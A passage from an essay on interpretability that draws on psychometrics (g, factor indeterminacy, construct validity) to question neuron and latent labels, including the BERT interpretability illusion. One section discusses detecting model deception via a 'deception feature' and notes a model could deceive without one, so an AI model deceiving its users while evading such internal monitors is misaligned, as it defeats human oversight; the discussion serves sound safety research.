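In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked step 3 as reification, the mistake of treating a named statistical summary as a real thing that causes what it summarises. He imagined a factor analysis of his age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies. Because all five increase over time, the analysis would produce a large general factor, but nobody would think that factor was a real thing.

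The arithmetic behind this argument is hard to dispute. Any table of positive correlations has a first principal component on which every measure loads positively, whatever produced the correlations. Finding such a component in test scores therefore adds nothing to step 1. Gould also relied on Thurstone's rotations, which remove the general factor without any loss of fit.

A defender of $g$ can reply that a good fit to one factor is more informative than a large first component. Spearman's condition, that $r_{12}r_{34}$ equals $r_{13}r_{24}$, fails for most tables of positive correlations. When it holds, a common cause would explain why. This is a fair reply, but how much it supports $g$ depends on whether anything else would produce the same pattern.

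### Overlapping bonds

The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Godfrey Thomson proposed that the mind contains very many small, independent processes, which they called bonds. Each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap, and no general ability is involved.

A made-up case shows how well this imitates $g$. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important bonds, and a person's score on a test is the sum of the strengths of the bonds it uses. Test A uses 640 of them and test B uses 360, both picked at random, so they share about 230. Their correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

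$$r_{AB} = \frac{230}{\sqrt{640 \times 360}} = 0.48 = 0.8 \times 0.6$$

In general, if two tests use shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the bonds, their correlation is about $\sqrt{p_i}\times\sqrt{p_j}$. A single factor with loadings $\sqrt{p_i}$ and $\sqrt{p_j}$ would give the same correlation, so Spearman's condition holds. An analyst would find one factor, with a loading of 0.8 for test A and 0.6 for test B, but the loadings would reflect how many bonds each test uses.

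Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections to this theory, from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests load highly on $g$, although a narrow test should use few bonds. Some apparently unrelated tests, such as scanning a picture and scanning one's memory, correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Brain damage sometimes causes a very specific impairment, but the theory predicts a general one. The first two objections rely on judging which processes a test uses by how it looks, and the Thurstones' synonym tests showed how unreliable that can be. The objection from brain damage seems harder to answer.

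### Mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which mental abilities might support one another as a child grows up. A better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make more efficient use of memory. They compare this to an ecologist who measures water quality, plant life and fish numbers in several lakes and finds that good lakes are better on every measure. A general lake factor could explain this pattern, but so could the parts of a healthy lake supporting one another.

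The model describes the growth of $W$ processes:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the current level of process $i$, $a_i$ sets how fast it grows, and $K_i$ is the level at which it would stop growing without help. $M_{ij}$ sets how much process $j$ helps process $i$. Growth stops when the right-hand side reaches zero, and the final levels then satisfy

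$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}x_j$$

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. They drew the limits $K_i$ independently, so a person with a high limit for one process was no more likely to have a high limit for another. The final levels were almost uncorrelated when every $M_{ij}$ was zero. Raising every $M_{ij}$ to 0.05 made them correlate at about 0.5, and a one-factor model then fitted them well, with a high loading for every process. The factor analysis looked much the same when they simulated a scenario like the conventional theory of $g$, with no mutual help and limits that correlated at 0.5.

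For these settings the equation for the final levels has a simple solution, in which $S$ is the sum of a person's 16 limits:

$$x_i = \frac{K_i + 0.2\,S}{1.05}$$

Every process ends up with the same share of $S$, and this alone produces a correlation of 0.51 between any two of them. Van der Maas and colleagues argue against calling $S$ general intelligence and concluding that $g$ exists, because people can have the same total for different reasons. One person might have exceptional limits for memory, another for language, and a third might have no low limits. On the conventional theory, by contrast, people with the same $g$ have the same amount of the same thing.

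The model can also reproduce more complicated results. When the processes form four groups and help each other strongly within groups and weakly across them, factor analysis yields four correlated factors with a general factor above them, much like those the Thurstones found.

VanderWeele's *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis* describes a possible real example. Analyses of questionnaires on anxiety and depression often suggest a single factor, but there is considerable evidence that each leads to the other. Two conditions related in this way would look like one to anyone who measured them only once.

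### What stability and prediction establish

Different test batteries give much the same $g$, which its defenders cite as evidence that it is not an accident of one set of tests. This would be a good answer to the objection that $g$ resembles Tom Swift's "intensity" factor, which depended on the metals in one shipment, but it does not help decide between $g$ and mutualism. If the 16 simulated processes were split into two batteries of eight, total scores on the two batteries would correlate at about 0.89, and the two general factors would correlate perfectly, because $S$ contributes equally to every process.

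The other main reply is that $g$ is useful for prediction. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) places it at the top of a widely accepted hierarchy of abilities, and says that more specific abilities improve long-range forecasts of important social outcomes. But a measure can predict well without tracking a single cause. VanderWeele shows this with the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-statement questionnaire whose answers fit one factor well. In a study of 12,998 older Americans, people in the top third of the scale were 26% less likely to die within four years than those in the bottom third.

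If the five answers were merely signs of one underlying satisfaction, each would predict survival in proportion to how strongly it reflected that satisfaction, but they did not. The risk ratio was 0.72 for "I am satisfied with my life" and 0.98, close to no association, for the statement about changing almost nothing if one could live again. VanderWeele's test rejected the single-cause hypothesis with a p-value of about $10^{-11}$. He thinks the scale may still be a good summary.

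Stability and prediction therefore support psychometric $g$. They make psychological $g$ somewhat more plausible, because a common cause would produce both, but so would the alternatives. Evidence about development might discriminate better. Test scores from the first three years of life barely correlate with scores at 18. The mutualism model predicts this, because the levels people finally reach do not depend on where their processes start or how fast they grow. Van der Maas and colleagues find theories of $g$ rather unspecific about development. But the prediction comes from the shape of the growth curve, so a theory of $g$ that adopted the same curve would make it too. (Infant tests also involve quite different tasks from adult ones, which would lower the correlation on any theory.)

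### Many variables that fit as the factor

Even if the defenders are right that a common cause exists, the tests may leave much open about what it is. As the previous section mentioned, the factor model does not fully determine people's factor scores. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, traces this problem to Edwin Wilson's review of Spearman's 1927 book, where Wilson pointed out that more than one variable could serve as $g$.

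The reason is easiest to see with one factor. Split it into the best estimate that the tests can give and a remainder:

$$\xi = \hat{\xi} + \tau$$

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the factor $\xi$ and its estimate $\hat{\xi}$. If the factor has variance 1, the estimate accounts for $\rho^2$ of it and the remainder $\tau$ for $1-\rho^2$. The model requires $\tau$ to have this variance and to be uncorrelated with every test, but nothing else. Reversing its sign therefore gives another variable, $\hat{\xi}-\tau$, that fits the model equally well, once the parts specific to each test change to compensate. The correlation between the two versions of the factor is

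$$\rho^2-(1-\rho^2) = 2\rho^2-1$$

and no two versions can correlate less than this.

If three tests correlate at 0.5 with one another, $\rho^2$ is 0.75, so the estimate's correlation with the factor, $\rho$, is 0.87. Two variables that both qualify as the factor can nevertheless correlate as low as 0.5. If the tests correlate at only 0.25, $\rho^2$ is 0.5 and $\rho$ is 0.71, and two qualifying variables can be uncorrelated. Someone could then be far above average on one and exactly average on the other. Peeters concludes that the loadings and factor correlations do not strictly determine what a factor means.

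Adding tests reduces the indeterminacy. With sixteen tests that correlate at 0.5, the lowest possible correlation between two versions of the factor is 0.88, and Peeters shows that the indeterminacy vanishes as the number of tests goes to infinity. Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, objects to relying on this, because it assumes that all the further tests would share the factor that the present tests have not determined. He adds that testing more people would not help either, since the problem remains even when the correlations are known exactly. These positions are compatible, because more tests do narrow the range, but an analyst who has only six cannot claim the precision that more would give.

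Psychometricians also disagree about what the indeterminacy means. One camp holds that there is a single factor and that the tests leave us uncertain about each person's score on it. The other holds that a factor is anything that satisfies the model's equations, so there are infinitely many. Believing in one true factor requires a reason from outside the equations.

A sparse autoencoder computes its latents' activations exactly, so the analogous doubt is about the "true feature" that a latent supposedly measures. The same bound holds for any three variables. If a latent correlates at $\rho$ with each of two properties of the input, the correlation between those properties can be as low as $2\rho^2-1$. A latent that correlates at 0.71 with deception could correlate just as well with, say, fictional dialogue, even if the two properties were unrelated in the corpus. If both correlations were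 0.87, the two properties could still correlate at only about 0.5.

### What entitles a test to its name

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how psychologists can justify saying that a test measures an attribute when there is no accepted measure of that attribute to compare it with. They answered that the attribute's name must get its meaning from a network of laws, which they called a nomological network. These laws connect the attribute to other attributes and to things people can observe, and researchers test the resulting predictions.

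In a hypothetical example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. We can use the test to predict sweating without a theory of what it measures. Calling it a test of anxiety is a bigger claim, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results suggest that the test measures anxiety rather than ambition.

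Cronbach and Meehl also saw how hard it is to name what a scale measures by looking at who scores highest. Psychologists had built one personality scale from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, and a clinician would also expect them among professional actors. Cronbach and Meehl invite the reader to write a short description that covers "both trigger-happy hunters and Broadway actors". They think a rough theory of the trait lets clinicians predict such results, and that a list of high-scoring groups cannot replace that theory. A latent's top twenty texts are a list of the same kind.

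New evidence can also change a factor's name. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a researcher finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities load on one factor, and decides that the factor is skill with words. Then the researcher finds that a block-building test with mimed instructions also loads heavily on it. Cronbach and Meehl accept factors as a convenient frame of reference, but they say that anyone who calls them "real dimensions" takes on a substantial burden of proof. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have followed their advice to test measures against nomological networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

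In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that this approach confuses how we find out whether a test is valid with what makes it valid. On their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They conclude that researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

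The two views can lead to different conclusions about $g$. If mutualism is true, a $g$ score could still be part of a network of confirmed predictions, and Cronbach and Meehl could accept it as a useful construct. Borsboom and colleagues would not consider the test a valid measure of $g$, because no such quantity would exist to cause the scores. Even if $g$ is real, it might not explain what happens inside one person. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a cause of differences between people need not operate within each individual.

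### "The model has a deception feature"

Suppose a latent's top examples are all about lying, and somebody reports that the model has a deception feature. For Cronbach and Meehl, this claim means little until the person making it says what else should be true if it is correct. If the claim is that the latent represents deceptive text, the latent should respond to fraud and betrayal in stories, including kinds of deception missing from the top examples. If the claim is that it represents the model deceiving its user, it should activate when the model asserts something that the model represents as false, but not when the model makes an honest mistake or summarises a novel about a con artist.

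These predictions conflict, so a response to the con artist supports the label on one reading and counts against it on the other. In a similar example from Cronbach and Meehl, one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that it is unclear what deception involves and whether current models have the mental states it requires.

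Borsboom's conditions are fairly easy to state for deceptive text. Such text exists, and researchers can check whether the latent's activation rises when they change a passage from honest to deceptive and keep everything else the same. The conditions are much more demanding for deception by the model. Some state of the model would have to amount to deceiving, and changes in that state would have to cause changes in the latent. If raising the latent makes the model lie more, that is valuable evidence, but it shows that the latent affects behaviour, while Borsboom's condition requires that deception affect the latent. To use this evidence to meet the condition, someone would have to argue that the latent's activation is itself part of the deceiving.

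In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for abilities such as reasoning in language models. He considers whether interpretability could supply the real internal causes that Borsboom requires, but finds the evidence fragmentary because the clearest results concern narrow things such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. He also notes that a rich network is easier to build for models than for people, since researchers can give the same model any number of tests. This seems right as practical advice, but detecting deception from a model's internals involves a claim about a cause, which behavioural correlations alone will not support.

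### Whether networks are made of features

So far the question has been whether a single latent's label is accurate. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 against a more general assumption he called the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that all of a network's computation consists of operations on directions, and that each direction represents one thing a person could understand. If so, a large enough list of labelled features would describe the model completely. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but objects to concluding that they represent everything this way.

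There may be no natural list of simple concepts. "Dog" could be one feature or a hundred, one for each breed. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, it uses six directions, but a large dictionary may learn nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape. Enlarging the dictionary would then add latents without describing the network any better.

A direction can also play a role in the computation without corresponding to anything in the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but nobody could work out what the counter does by looking at the inputs on which its value is highest. Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical task, although their top examples across the whole dataset suggested something more specific.

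The most far-reaching reason is that a system can act on knowledge that it does not store as a separate item. A chess program may prefer a move because it searched thousands of positions, without any internal variable that represents the reason. Explicit features also cannot explain every step of a computation. Saying that a network has an Arabic feature does not explain how it recognises Arabic until somebody explains how the feature does so.

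The best answer to Smith is that labels can be useful without the strong hypothesis. Williams and colleagues argue that a network, like an animal, need not have one true set of parts. A biologist may describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on the question, and all of these descriptions can refer to real causes. On this view, researchers should judge a set of features by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what the model does. A deception latent that passed such tests would be useful even if another dictionary divided the model differently.

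This is a good defence of individual features, and Smith largely agrees with it, since he thinks searching for explicit representations can turn up real examples of worrying behaviour. But it does not show that we can certify a model as safe by listing its features. If a model can pursue a goal without representing it as a direction, it could also deceive without a deception feature, so finding no such feature would be weak evidence that the model is honest.

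## A BERT neuron that changed meaning with the text it was shown

A label can also depend on which texts researchers run through the model. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered this at Google while labelling neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. Many neurons seemed to have clear meanings in the first collection of sentences they used, but many of those meanings disappeared when they tried other collections.

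The paper's main example is neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated it most strongly were about the meaning of a song, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Its top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with a date and reported an event, such as a football club entering talks about a new stadium or a British pilot ramming a German bomber. In online novels, its top sentences were about characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. A researcher who saw only the Quora questions would probably have called 221 the song-meaning neuron and had no reason to doubt the name.

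### Neurons against random directions

BERT places a special marker before each sentence, and its last layer computes 768 numbers for that marker. Bolukbasi and colleagues used these numbers as the sentence's embedding, or summary, and treated each number as a neuron. They sorted a corpus by each neuron's value and took the top ten sentences. They did the same for random directions, each a sum of all 768 numbers with random weights, and also drew sets of ten sentences at random.

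Two people read each set and noted any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared, such as quoted speech or a similar length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were looking at top sentences or random ones. The table gives the number of sets in which both readers found a pattern.

| Corpus | Sentences | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
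|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| Other Wikipedia text | 203,736 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| Novels | 198,085 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 624,712 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The readers found few patterns in random sentences, so they were not seeing patterns everywhere. Sorting by activation does bring similar sentences together, but it worked as well for random directions as for neurons. The patterns were also about as strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. They changed with the corpus, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

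### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. One is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of English. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy from its embedding, so the four corpora occupy mostly separate regions of the 768-dimensional space. The top sentences in a given direction therefore come from a different region for each corpus.

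This explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. For that, the paper points to clustering: BERT gives similar sentences similar embeddings, so sentences at the far end of a direction are often neighbours. It distinguishes three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction of its own. Sentences about it become more common as one moves that way, from any starting point.
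- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but the direction works only in the region where one corpus lies.
- A local concept is just a cluster. Sentences about mathematics might sit close together without there being any direction of increasing mathematics.

A reader who sees ten sentences about mathematics can't tell which of these causes produced the pattern. To test whether clusters did, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a direction's top sentences were about as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours in the full space. Their score is 1 if the two sets of distances have the same distribution and 0 if the distributions don't overlap. It averaged 0.026 for sets of sentences with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), but both scores are close to zero. This is decent evidence that clustering contributes to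 the patterns, but weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that clustering is their main source.

A few unusual sentences also turned up in the top ten for many neurons. On Quora, the 1% of questions whose embeddings were farthest from the rest filled 48% of top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and one about a Noel Gallagher song was in the top ten for 40. Neuron 221's song questions may have been in its top ten partly because BERT gives such questions extreme embeddings. But the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 1%, and even 10%.

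The remaining cause is the readers themselves. One of the six found 0.56 patterns per set on average and another found 1.6.

BERT does seem to have some global concepts. The researchers divided each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common words or word pieces occurred in each group. Within a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, a small share but far more than chance would produce across all four. The words most often involved included "can", "is" and "was". Someone reading ten top examples would hardly notice a few extra uses of "is", so they can miss the stable part of what a neuron tracks and see only a more striking pattern that doesn't hold across corpora.

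### Clusters in two dimensions

A made-up example shows how clustering can do this even when the axes have no meaning. Suppose a model summarises each sentence with two numbers, and every sentence lies within 0.4 of its topic's centre. Each topic has many sentences, and the centres' positions are arbitrary. In a corpus of questions, songs are centred at (4, 1), mathematics at (−1, 4), jobs at (−4, −1) and travel at (1, −4). In an encyclopedia, battles are centred at (3, 2), census figures at (−2, 3), football at (−3, −2) and chemistry at (2, −3).

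| Direction | Top ten questions (typical activation) | Top ten encyclopedia sentences (typical activation) |
|---|---|---|
| First axis: (1, 0) | songs (4) | battles (3) |
| Second axis: (0, 1) | mathematics (4) | census figures (3) |
| Rotated 45 degrees: (0.71, 0.71) | songs (3.5) | battles (3.5) |
| Rotated the other way: (0.71, −0.71) | travel (3.5) | chemistry (3.5) |

For every row in the table, a person could confidently label the direction from either corpus, but the two labels would disagree. These rows are typical, since in each corpus about four out of five of all possible directions have a top ten from a single topic. The rest fall between two topics, and their top tens may mix the two.

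Pooling the corpora helps only sometimes. On the rotated directions, the pooled top ten would probably include both topics, so the reader would see that each direction responds to more than one. On the first axis, every song question scores higher than every battle example, so the pooled top ten would contain only song questions.

### Are the neurons' axes special?

The BERT experiment measured how serious the rotation problem from factor analysis is in a real network. If 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions have coherent top sentences, then finding coherent top sentences for a neuron is very weak evidence that its axis is special.

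An earlier sign of this came from image networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked at the images that most strongly activated single units in a handwritten-digit network and in AlexNet, a network for photographs. They found that the images that most strongly activated a random direction were just as alike. One random direction in the digit network, for instance, seemed to respond to a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning was in the space as a whole and not in individual units. However, they compared the images by eye, without blind readers or a count.

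A stricter test gave a different answer for AlexNet. *Network Dissection* (2017) matched units to concepts outlined in pictures, and found that randomly rotating one layer reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80%. Both results can be right, because a direction's top images can resemble one another even if the direction doesn't match any listed concept across a whole collection of pictures. The neurons' axes may therefore be special in a way that top examples can't reveal.

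Whether a layer has special axes seems to depend on the operations it applies. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports that rotation reduced the number of matching units in a normal ResNet-50, another image network, but made no difference in a version without activation functions such as ReLU at the outputs tested. This fits the earlier example of rotating two neurons before a ReLU.

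### How far the BERT result goes

BERT's sentence embeddings come from its residual stream, where no such function acts on each number. There was therefore little reason to expect the 768 axes to be special in the first place, and the result does not show that neurons just after a ReLU are no better than random directions. (Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and thought the illusion occurred there too, but those embeddings also come from the residual stream.)

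The samples were also small. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that the paper reports no confidence intervals. With 25 sets for neurons and 33 for random directions, the true rate for neurons could be roughly 20 percentage points higher or lower than the rate for random directions, so the experiment rules out a very large advantage for neurons but not a moderate one.

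Each neuron may have had several meanings, or one meaning at several strengths. For each neuron and each pair of corpora, the researchers compared the ranges of the top ten activations. The ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. In those cases, the pattern in the stronger corpus, such as songs on the first axis of the example, could be called the neuron's real meaning. That label would describe the strongest inputs, but it would still be wrong about what the neuron responds to on Wikipedia. Someone who only had Wikipedia would also not know that stronger examples existed elsewhere.

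Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) ran the closest thing to a replication in another language model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe units in the residual stream of the small model Pythia-70M from top examples, and scored each description by how well it predicted activations on other texts. The stream's axes did no better than random directions. Sparse autoencoder latents did better than both, although their advantage was minimal in the last layer. Some units can therefore beat random directions when the test is prediction, a comparison that BERT's neurons failed when judged on coherence alone.

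### How labels depend on the corpus

A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on the corpus in models other than BERT, and with methods other than reading top examples. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the concept-matching method to label 123 neurons of an image network twice, each time with a different collection of pictures. They judged that 60 of the neurons received very different labels (an appendix gives 69). Neuron 239 was labelled a pool-table neuron with one collection and a horse neuron with the other.

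Such neurons may respond to both things. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by scoring each label on the other collection, and only seven of the 69 passed the usual threshold there. They took this to mean that polysemantic neurons were not the main explanation. The test is less conclusive than it looks, because a concept can also score zero if the other collection lacks it or has it under another name. "Bus" scored zero on one collection every time, and that collection's label for a bus appears to be "autobus". Some of the mismatches are also fairly mild, such as "car" and "bus".

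A feature can get a bad label when the corpus lacks the concept it represents. *FADE* (2025) mentions a latent for new lines that was poorly described because preprocessing had removed the new lines from the texts. *From Input to Output*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a subtler case from Google's language model Gemma 2. The word "the" dominated Neuronpedia's 45 stored examples for one latent. When Liu and colleagues tried all 255,994 ordinary tokens in the model's vocabulary, one at a time, the latent fired on 22, including "InThe", the Italian "nella" and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. None of the 22 was in the stored examples.

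Even then, the label was hard to get right. The description "Italian prepositional articles" got perfect scores on the paper's two tests, one with texts that should activate the latent and one with similar texts that should not. Yet the strongest activations Liu and colleagues list were for the English strings "InThe" and "inthe". Testing tokens alone can also miss what a latent responds to. Another latent fired on none of them alone, but fired on 39 when "Despite" came first.

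Most researchers deal with the problem by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect the neurons it studies, because their top examples come from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed corpus. It acknowledges that this would not help with a neuron whose strongest activations all came from one kind of text. *NeuronScope* (2026) pools chat logs and web pages before labelling neurons. This is better than using Quora alone, but a pooled top ten can still come entirely from one source, as the two-dimensional example shows. Labelling neurons separately on each corpus and comparing the results would reveal more.

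No collection of texts is certain to contain a unit's real extremes. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, used optimisation to construct artificial inputs for 924 BERT neurons. These reached an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best single word. But the artificial inputs did not resemble any word, so it is unclear whether they matter for how BERT handles text. (The comparison also left out full sentences, which might activate the neurons more than single words do.)

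A sparse autoencoder's training corpus determines which latents are available to label. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained only on medical text learned more specific and more interpretable medical latents than general-purpose ones. With such specialised training, however, a label that works on medical notes may fail on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, latents for recognising answerable questions transferred inconsistently to other datasets.

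The same issue has come up with recent claims that most neurons in modern language models are individually understandable. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the interpretability company Goodfire used to reach this conclusion, and suggests trying gibberish, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The post includes no experiment, but these are sensible texts to try because people often want labels to help them anticipate how a model will behave in unusual situations, which are rare in an ordinary corpus.

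## Image networks: what the strongest images let people predict

The readers in the BERT experiment only had to find something that several sentences shared, and they managed this for random directions too. Researchers working on image networks have given people the harder task of looking at the images that activate a unit most, then predicting how the unit will respond to images they haven't seen. In some versions of this task people do much better than chance, which is the best evidence that extreme examples carry information about a unit.

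### Photographs and synthetic images

Most of this work uses InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes. The units in these experiments are channels. A channel applies the same weights at every position in an image, and its activation for the whole image is the average over those positions.

There are two ways to get an extreme image for a unit. One is to sort photographs by activation and keep the top few, as in the labelling routine. The other is to construct an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible, which researchers call feature visualisation:

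$$\mathbf{x}^* = \underset{\mathbf{x}}{\arg\max}\ \big(a(\mathbf{x})-\lambda R(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of pixel values, $a(\mathbf{x})$ is the unit's activation, $R(\mathbf{x})$ is a penalty for images with unwanted properties such as noise, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The computer starts from random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the quantity in brackets. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the quantity, and repeats both steps.

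Without the penalty, the image usually looks like noise to a person, even though it activates the unit strongly. The penalty is one of several methods, called regularisers, that make the images easier to read. Another shifts or rotates the image slightly at random during the process, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. A third pushes a set of images for the same unit to differ, in case the unit responds to several things. These regularisers help, but they also make the image partly reflect what their designers think an image should look like.

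The argument for synthetic images is that they might separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. A photograph of a dog's eye nearly always includes the rest of the dog's face, so a reader can't tell whether the eye or the face activates the unit. An image optimised to activate the unit need not include the face if the eye is enough.

### Choosing between two photographs

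*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much natural images and synthetic feature visualizations each help people predict a unit's activation. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit most and nine that activate it least. They then had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, activates it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. Participants learned the correct answer after each trial.

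| Reference images | Participants in the experiment | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest | 23 | 73% | 64% |

Without reference images, people's accuracy was close to chance. Both kinds of reference image improved it, but photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, improved it more and led to answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Participants who knew about image networks did no better than those who didn't, and people did only slightly better on units chosen for being easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones.

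The images that activate a unit least, which the usual labelling routine leaves out, were useful too. Three participants said these images were important to their decisions.

These results are better evidence for extreme examples than for labels, because nobody in the experiment had to write a label. A participant could succeed by noticing that one of the new photographs looked more like the references, without being able to say how. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants chose correctly and could not see how they had done it. The experiment also does not compare units with random directions, so it does not show whether people would do as well with any direction in the same layer.

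### Covering part of an image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether people learn which part of an image matters. They took photographs that strongly activate a unit, made two copies of each, and covered part of each copy with a square. In one copy, the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other it was where it lowered it least. Participants saw nine reference images and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

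The experiment involved 323 online workers and two of the researchers, who served as experts. Workers with no reference images were right 60% of the time, presumably because they could guess that covering the main object in a photograph usually lowers the activation. Workers who saw synthetic images were right about 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch were right between 66% and 67% of the time. The experts did only slightly better than the workers.

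Simple rules did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives 63%, as does choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch. The references added about four percentage points to what a person could achieve by common sense. If synthetic images separated a dog's eye from its face, their advantage should have appeared in this test.

The test was limited by the square's fixed size, which meant it could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. Performance also varied a lot between units. People did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but on most units they did no better than chance or just above it. Still, someone who has seen only a unit's top images should be cautious about a label that picks out one part of what they show.

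### Larger and newer networks

InceptionV1 is old and small. Larger networks might be easier to interpret because they have more units and so might not need to use one unit for several things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by running the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

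The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from one million to 400 million images, but neither network size nor training set size made much difference. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, though they did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on InceptionV1. People did better with photographs than with synthetic images wherever the researchers compared the two.

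They also looked for properties that might make a unit easy to read. Units that were active on fewer images were not noticeably easier, which is awkward for the argument that a sparse unit should stand for a single concept. (These were ordinary units in image networks, though, and sparse autoencoder latents may be different.)

### Extreme images and ordinary ones

All of these scores come from photographs at the two extremes of a unit's activation range. For two networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task with less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation, and kept the reference images the same. Performance dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the collection does. With synthetic reference images, performance fell close to chance.

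The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This suggests that the strongest images are not a separate group to which the unit responds for a different reason, which would have made the harder task unfair. Units that people could interpret well in the easy task did not necessarily stay interpretable in the harder ones.

Some decline is inevitable, and a simple model shows how much. Suppose that a person's impression of how well an image matches the references has a correlation of $r$ with the unit's activation, and that both follow a normal distribution. If one image is $z$ standard deviations above the average activation and the other is $z$ below it, the chance of choosing correctly is

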